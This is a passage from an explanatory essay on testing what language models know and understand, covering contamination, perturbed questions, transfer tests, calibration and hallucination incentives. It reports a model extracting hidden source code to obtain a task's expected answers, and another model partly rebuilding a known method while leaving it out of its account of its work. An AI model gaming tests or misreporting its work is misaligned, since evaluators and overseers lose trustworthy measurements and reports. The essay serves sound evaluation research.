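But to name the league, the model also needs to know which league the team belongs to, so a checker who gets a wrong answer should ask about that fact separately. If the model knows both facts, the checker can put them in the prompt and ask the original question again. If the model now succeeds, it can combine the facts when given them, so the original problem was probably in retrieving them together. If it still fails, the problem is more likely to be in the reasoning.

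In this invented example, a checker tests a model on the capitals of 100 countries. All 100 capitals lie on rivers. Each row adds a requirement to the ones above it.

| The model must also | Question about Germany | Capitals it still "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one question | What is the capital of Germany? | 90 |
| Answer two more wordings | Which city is Germany's capital? | 81 |
| Reject the negation | True or false: Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | 76 |
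| Answer the reverse | Berlin is the capital of which country? | 72 |
| Reject another city | Is Munich the capital of Germany? | 69 |
| Use the fact | Which river flows through Germany's capital? | 55 |

The same model counts as knowing 90 capitals by the first standard and 55 by the last. For the 14 capitals lost in the last row, the checker names each city and asks which river flows through it, and the model gets nine wrong. Those nine failures show a gap in its knowledge of rivers, so they shouldn't count against its knowledge of capitals. Not counting them as failures raises the score from 55 to 64. In the other five cases, the model knows both facts but didn't combine them. Whether those five should count against it depends on how much consistency the checker's definition of knowledge requires.

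### Multiple choice or free answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can get them right by guessing. Say a model scores 70 percent on 100 questions with four options each (another invented example). The usual correction assumes that it either knows the answer or picks one of the options at random. If s is the score, m the number of options and k the share it knows, then:

s = k + (1 − k)/m

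k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m) = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60

The model knew 60 answers and guessed the other 40, of which it got 10 right. The correction can't tell which 10 those were.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the model is assumed to guess. If the model could always rule out two options, it would guess right half the time, and the same score would mean that it knew only 40 answers. If it never guessed and was mistaken about 30 questions, it knew 70. A model may also favour an option because of its position. Calderon and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the options so that the right answer appeared twice in each of the four positions.

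A model that has to write its own answer gets much less help than one that chooses from listed options. But the most common answer may still be a good guess, as the 22 percent score on the fill-in-the-blank test showed. Whether to offer options depends on the claim being tested. A doctor who asks an open question about a patient needs a model that can produce the diagnosis, but a doctor comparing three suspected diseases may only need a model that can recognise the right one.

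### Answer keys and grading

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. Some of its answers were wrong, some questions were ambiguous, and 119 were about when towns in Colombia were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics, and checking the answers against other sources.

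The effect on scores was noticeable. When Haas and colleagues resolved conflicts between sources and gave acceptable ranges for numerical answers, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model hadn't changed. They then removed questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and its final score was 55.6. This was the highest score at the time, September 2025, and put it ahead of GPT-5. (Haas and colleagues also work at Google.)

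The score of 55.6 isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted. If a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, the two shares are 0.60 and 0.75, and the F1 score is:

2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100

The test by Haas and colleagues doesn't estimate what share of all facts a model knows, because they deliberately kept questions that earlier models had got wrong. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall only 11 to 12 percent of the facts when they could reason first. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark of unchanging facts that many people ask about and Wikipedia supports, but this benchmark also includes only questions that models found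 difficult. Scores on tests selected for difficulty are useful for comparing models. To check a claim about what a model knows about Addison's disease, for example, the checker needs a sample of the questions that doctors ask.

Large tests also usually need another model to judge whether a free-form answer matches the key. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same answers ten times and examined those that received inconsistent grades. One question was how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The answer in the key was 200, and the answer being graded was three a minute, or 180 an hour. Other difficult answers were correct but included extra details, or were so hedged that it was unclear whether the model being tested had attempted the question.

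Calderon and colleagues compared graders from two companies and found that they agreed on 98.2 percent of answers, so the choice of grader probably didn't change the results. The grades could still be wrong, because both graders used the same answer key and could repeat its mistakes. People still need to check a sample of the answers, especially those the graders disagree about.

### Tools and reasoning

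SimpleQA Verified forbids search tools because it measures what a model can recall from its weights. A hospital that uses a model with a search tool needs a score for the model and tool together.

Reasoning tokens are a harder case because they don't bring in outside information. Without them, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the Wikipedia facts, more than twice the share they missed with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has encoded. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts that weren't encoded. A model can also work out an answer from other facts, so the researchers didn't allow reasoning when they tested whether a fact was encoded. Testing a model with and without reasoning shows whether it can recall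 a fact directly or needs to reason first.

### Failures with other causes

A model can also fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to its competence. Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking this a form of anthropocentric bias, in which researchers judge models by human standards without good reason. For example, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The required format can also hide an ability, as van Duijn and colleagues note of one test about a character's false belief.

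The opposite mistake is to dismiss a success because the model achieved it in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and argue that a method should be judged by whether it works on new cases, not by whether people use it. A model that stores "Berlin is the capital of Germany" separately from "Germany's capital is Berlin" may still know the fact. But every fact then needs to be tested in both directions, because success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

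An explanation that excuses a model's failure also needs evidence, or no test could count against the model. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet, the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. A checker could test that explanation by printing each letter's position next to the letter. If the models then solved the puzzles, counting was probably the obstacle. If they still failed, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would look more likely.

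## Telling understanding from memory

A model that answers every version of a question correctly may still have been trained on the answers. Test questions and their answers appear on websites and in code repositories, where developers also collect training text. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

Relying on memory isn't always a fault. Nobody can work out from first principles that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so remembering it is enough. Reliance on memory matters for claims about understanding, because memorised cases of Addison's disease may not help a model with a new patient. A checker who suspects that a model is relying on memory can check the training data first, then try new questions, altered questions and finally different tasks.

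### Searching the training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything it used to train its OLMo 2 models. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched that text for the exact names of people, places and concepts, and had another model write multiple-choice questions from passages that contained them. They tested OLMo 2 on these questions and on questions about events after March 2025, which it could not have read about. The largest version, with 32 billion weights, correctly answered 80 to 83 percent of the questions based on its training data and 44 percent of those about later events. The version with 7 billion weights did worse on both, but the gap was again roughly 40 points.

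Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the unseen questions. To remove any that older knowledge could answer, they asked each of three OLMo 2 models every question 11 times without the options, and kept a question only if all 33 answers were wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this favours questions the models fail. The 44 percent also probably depends heavily on the options, since no model had answered any of these questions correctly without them.

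A search for exact names or sentences misses translations and paraphrases. Finding a passage also doesn't prove the model remembers it, since the largest version still got about a fifth of the seen questions wrong. A right answer to an unseen question may be a lucky guess, so Ye and colleagues also sampled each answer repeatedly to see whether it was stable. But on one set of unseen news questions, the largest version chose the same option for a given question 79 percent of the time on average and was right only 44 percent of the time.

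### Questions written after the cut-off

When the training data is secret, a checker can write new questions that resemble those in an existing test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems (squared rank correlation 0.36), which suggests that those models had partly memorised them. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and even those with the largest gaps could solve many of the new problems.

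A smaller invented test shows how to read such a gap. A model gets 180 of 200 old questions right (90 percent) and 156 of 200 new ones (78 percent), so the gap is 12 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary with a different random choice of questions, is:

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/200) = 0.036, or 3.6 points

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 5 to 19 points, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the checker can't tell from the interval whether memory is the cause, because the new questions may be harder. Suppose the model has memorised nothing, and correctly answers 95 percent of easy questions and 55 percent of hard ones, wherever they come from. The following mixture would produce the same scores.

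| Set | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 175 | 25 | 180 |
| New | 115 | 85 | 156 |

To separate the two explanations, the checker can give both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before anyone wrote either set. If that older model scores 72 percent on the old questions and 61 percent on the new ones, difficulty could account for 11 of the 12 points. The remaining point is very uncertain, with an interval of about −11 to 13 points if the four scores are treated as independent. The checker would need many more questions to rule out a moderate effect of memory. The comparison is also rough because hard questions may lower a weaker model's score more.

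Questions are new only until someone publishes them, so unpublished research can supply new ones for a while. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and this grading takes a lot of expert time.

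Even a new question can't test understanding if the model can find the answer during the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks, and in one of them the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR found that the model's score depended heavily on how such attempts were counted. A search of the training data would not have revealed the extraction, so the checker also has to read the records of what the model did.

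### Changing the details

Altering an old question takes less work than writing a new one, and it keeps the difficulty closer to the original. Some changes should not affect the answer, such as changing the patient's name in a diagnosis question or the order in which the doctor lists the symptoms.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied this idea to GSM8K in 2024. They turned 100 of its problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, with names and numbers they could change. Changing the names had a fairly small effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more, even though the solution method stayed the same. That difference is a sign of memory only if the new numbers are no harder to calculate with than the old ones.

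They also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent. A pupil might make the same mistake, because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers. The result is therefore better evidence that the models relied on the habits of school problems than that they had memorised particular ones. School arithmetic is now too easy to distinguish the leading models, but the method also works for harder subjects.

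Other changes to a question should change the answer. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that reasons from the symptoms should reject the remaining diagnoses, but one that relies on a familiar pairing of symptoms and disease will probably pick the nearest match. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 9 points lower on the changed questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower, falling from 81 to 43 percent.

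The new option may also have been harder because exam questions rarely have "none" as the right answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Changing the patient's details instead of the answer options avoids that problem. For example, a doctor could rewrite a published case of Addison's disease so that the patient has the pale skin and normal potassium of pituitary failure. If the model still says "Addison's disease", it has probably matched the case to one it knows. If it changes its answer when the new details change the diagnosis and keeps it when they don't, memory of the published case can't explain its answers.

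### Explaining a concept and using it

Textbook definitions are easy to memorise, so a model's explanation of a concept may be weak evidence that it can use the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then broke the scheme and recognised the mistake. The researchers argue that no person would do all three.

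They start from the question of why a short exam works for people. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write f* for the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S that meets this condition:

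if a human interpretation f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but still misunderstands the concept. The keystone is a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

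To find out how common this is, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. The tasks included identifying whether two words formed a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme), writing a game with a strictly dominant strategy, and completing a haiku with a missing section. Economics students and behavioural scientists supplied or labelled some of the material.

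The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and the same share of the editing tasks. On the classification tasks, they got about 28 percent of the examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues published this as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions right.

The researchers also looked for contradictions within a model. In one test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate query which it was. In another, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The table gives some of the results as error rates, without the doubling.

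| Model | Misjudged its own example | Misgraded its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

Mancoridis and colleagues treat the grading result as a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model that marks its own answer wrong misunderstood the concept either when it answered or when it graded, and wrong answers that it marks as right don't count against it. But the two columns rank the models in nearly opposite orders, which would be odd if both measured how coherent a model's concepts are. One of the researchers' examples suggests that a model might also mark its own answer wrong because it lost count. Claude wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they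 were third cousins, then later marked that answer wrong. Many people who understand what cousins are would also lose count of the generations.

That example also weakens the claim that people never fail in this way. The researchers defend the difficulty of their tasks with examples of failures that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Scores from people who had defined the same concepts correctly would be more convincing. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of the time or money already spent on it, and still fail to recognise it in a story. The study does show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. Also requiring some correct classifications made only a modest difference.

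Queloz and Beckmann offer a way to explain such failures without concluding that the model lacks understanding. They compare a model to a jury whose members change each day, with each new group reading the notes left on a table and adding its own. Even if those notes include a sound argument, the jurors may be swayed by worse ones. Similarly, GPT-4o may have had a sound procedure for recognising rhymes that determined its answer when it checked the words, while other processes determined what it wrote in the poem. For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding therefore requires sound machinery that the model uses reliably in the right cases and that controls its output. By that standard, GPT-4o would have had part of what it needed to understand the rhyme scheme, but that part didn't control the output when it wrote the poem.

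The reply is plausible for the poem because GPT-4o recognised the mistake. A checker could test it further by asking the model to check each rhyme before it finishes a line. If the poems improved a great deal, the model probably had the ability all along. The reply has less support when a model can't spot the mistake afterwards, because there is then no sign that it had a sound procedure that could have been overridden.

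### Transfer to a new task

Someone who understands the principle behind one task should find it easier to learn another that depends on the same principle. Johannes Kepler could use the shapes of planets' orbits to predict where the planets would go, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network had progressed from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

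They trained a network of the same type as a language model, with 109 million weights, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data contained only sequences of positions, and the network learned to predict the next one. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999), so it had clearly done more than store orbits the way LOOK-UP stored falls.

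The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had used this law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn the force. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They next fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly produced the correct law every time.

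That comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, m₂, and the network was not. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light balls fall together, so the positions contained very little information about m₂. This probably explains some of the errors in the size of the force, but it doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance, which the network could calculate from the positions.

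Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test that didn't depend on forces. They created 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned the network on each. This tested its inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to learn from few examples. If the network relied on these Newtonian quantities, it would give similar outputs for orbits where the quantities were similar. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for very different orbits and different outputs for similar ones.

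Networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello had a related weakness. Their top choice was a legal move about 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, though the boards it drew frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all that its training rewarded. In the Harvard Gazette, Vafa describes a model with much the same fault, which gave good directions around Manhattan from an incoherent map.

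These were small networks, each trained on a single kind of sequence. Their results show that a network can predict new cases very well without relying on the underlying law, so a checker also needs to ask questions of a different type. The results don't show that a large language model, which has read physics textbooks, would fail in the same way. In a transfer test of a model that is supposed to understand Addison's disease, a checker might ask it to predict how a patient's blood salts would change if a doctor stopped the hormone treatment.

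### Discoveries that may not be new

The most demanding test of understanding is to ask for something nobody has taught the model, but this test is also the easiest to spoil. For a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models that had never seen the method tried to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

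By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of its work, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye concluded that memory accounted for most of its score. Someone who had read only the score and the model's account could easily have thought the model had invented its approach.

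However, memory wasn't enough for full success. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the original paper, even when Epoch AI supplied its text. Carrying out a known method evidently required abilities beyond knowing about it, so the contaminated test still measured those abilities, though it no longer measured invention.

Owen and Bye could easily spot the memory because they knew which paper to look for. When a model makes a real discovery, there may be nobody who knows what it could have remembered. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases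 (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), and narrowed them down to 20 candidates. One was next to a long row of evenly spaced repeats, which resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published this, but had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he later called the two results "essentially the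 same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking the work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous" implies.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. It accepted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but not the repeats or the partner gene. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, adds that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. It links this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. People directed the later analysis, but the report says the search ran without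 human intervention.

Mestre's team may well have found the repeats first, but that wouldn't show that Claude remembered their work, because anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA can see the repeats. The transcripts and internal signals support Anthropic's account of how Claude noticed them. They are weaker evidence of why Claude thought the repeats were important, since a model that had read about the system would also respond to repeated DNA, and its written reasoning might not mention what it remembered.

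Outsiders can't search Claude's training data, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word that it contains nothing from the Copenhagen team. The company could let an independent group search the data for the DNA sequences and for "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for the enzymes. It could also hide invented repeats beside other enzymes in a database and run the agents again. If the agents flagged the invented repeats, that would show that Claude can make this kind of discovery without having read about it, but it wouldn't prove that Claude did so in September.

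## Asking a system what it knows and how sure it is

A model's account of its own work can leave out what the model remembered, as GPT-6 Astra's account did when the model partly rebuilt a known training method. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model will still often want to ask how sure it is. To treat the reply as evidence, the doctor needs to know how often similar replies have been right. It also helps to know whether the reply depends on anything inside the model that an outsider couldn't see.

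### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because one dry day can't show that 70 percent was wrong.

In the earlier example, the hospital followed up 500 puzzling cases and found that 450 of the model's diagnoses were right. Suppose the model also stated its confidence in each diagnosis (the figures are again invented).

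| Stated confidence | Cases | Right diagnoses | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 288 | 96% | 3 points |
| 90% | 150 | 129 | 86% | 4 points |
| 80% | 50 | 33 | 66% | 14 points |

A common summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the number of cases:

(300 × 3 + 150 × 4 + 50 × 14) / 500 = 4.4 points

The model is overconfident at every level, but its confidence is still useful because a doctor who has seen the table can read "80 percent" as roughly two chances in three. That row has only 50 cases, so the true share of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 79 percent.

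A low calibration error doesn't by itself make a model's confidence useful. A model that gave 90 percent confidence for all 500 patients and was right about 450 of them would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the doctor decide which diagnoses to doubt. Its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones would be 0.5. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a perfectly calibrated model, one that answers every question wrongly and reports 0 percent confidence each time.

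Models can also be badly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, most models had calibration errors above 70 percent in mid-2025. A model that gave a confidence of 85 percent on every question and got 15 percent right would have a calibration error of 70 percent.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Training to predict text pushes this towards calibration. Suppose a word comes next in 70 percent of similar passages. Under the logarithmic rule used in training, a model that gives the word a probability of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.9 receives 0.76, so training moves the probability towards 0.7. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4,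 which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage of training. It was less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole replies and no longer penalises a poor match with the frequencies in text.

When a model answers in its own words, token probability reflects both doubt about the facts and choice of words. A model that is certain of the diagnosis may still divide its probability between "Addison's disease" and "primary adrenal failure". Reasoning tokens cause the opposite problem, because once a model has written "so this must be Addison's", it will give the name a probability near 1 in the final answer, however weak the reasoning was.

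Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "true". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The method avoids the problem of wording, because the reply is always one of two words. But the model uses the same weights to produce the answer and to judge it, so it is likely to label a firmly learned mistake "true".

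A user who cannot see the model's probabilities can ask it for a percentage, known as its stated confidence. This works with any product, but the model generates "90 percent" in the same way as the rest of its reply, so the number may mostly reflect how confident people sound when they write about similar subjects.

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used to detect made-up answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The checker asks the same question several times with random sampling and groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

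H = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose ten samples for the patient with dark skin give these diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Samples |
|---|---|
| Addison's disease | 4 |
| Primary adrenal failure | 3 |
| Failure of the adrenal glands themselves | 1 |
| Pituitary failure | 1 |
| Iron overload | 1 |

Treating all five wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.42. But the first three mean the same thing, so the groups are really 8, 1 and 1:

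H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.64

For ten answers, the value ranges from 0 if they all have the same meaning to 2.30 if each has a different meaning. The model is fairly consistent in answering adrenal failure and merely varies its phrasing.

High semantic entropy is a good reason to distrust an answer, because at most one of several conflicting answers can be right. Low entropy is a weaker reason to trust one, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. OLMo 2 showed something close to this on unseen news questions, where it usually chose the same option but was right less than half the time.

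### Why models guess

DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. Kalai and colleagues call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, as most researchers do, and trace them to two causes.

The first is training to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

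A calibrated model can still make errors. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 days an equal probability. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it then picks a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. It could avoid the error by replying "I don't know", and later training can teach it to do so.

The second cause is scoring, which works against that later training. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined scored answers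 this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Let t be the confidence above which it should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

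p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 for t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, a model that is 80 percent sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60 percent sure can expect to lose 0.6.

The argument shows which behaviour the usual scoring rewards, but not how much of the guessing that reward causes. Human ratings may also contribute, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer replies that agree with them.

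### Results when wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, the set of short questions about obscure facts, without mentioning any penalty. The last three rows apply different penalties to the same answers to show how much the choice of scoring matters.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined to answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
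| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, but o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, and o4-mini scored 20.2 percent.

Those figures also show that when GPT-5-mini said it didn't know an answer, it usually didn't. It gained only 5.8 points by answering about another 62 percent of the questions. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9 percent of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43 percent of those it had chosen to answer.

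Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2026, this time attaching the scoring rule to every question. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.46 points per question, Grok 4 scored 0.22, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.14. As the penalty rose to 3 and then 9, the models declined more often, but not nearly often enough. All four scored below zero at both penalties, worse than if they had declined every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the attempted answers were right, even though answering was worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence.

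A simple check reduced the overconfidence. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (When there was no penalty, the model picked the better answer instead of declining.)

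Newer models do better on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis that gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. At its launch only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Fable 5.1 was right on 67 percent of the questions, so it must have been wrong on about 24 percent and declined most of the remaining 9. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, which suits a doctor who needs to be at least 75 percent sure, the same answers would have scored about −5. That doctor would be slightly better off with no answers to questions like these, unless the model became more cautious when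 told the stakes.

Artificial Analysis reports that, on the current version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. It needs to be read together with accuracy, because a model can keep it low by declining almost every question. That may be why MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, at 1 percent.

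### Concepts inserted into a model

These scores don't show what a model's confidence is based on. GPT-5-mini may have declined a question because its search for the fact failed, or because the question looked obscure. Only the first reason would require access to the model's internal state, since anyone reading the question could notice that it looks obscure.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

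1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network because developers trained it to do so fails this condition.
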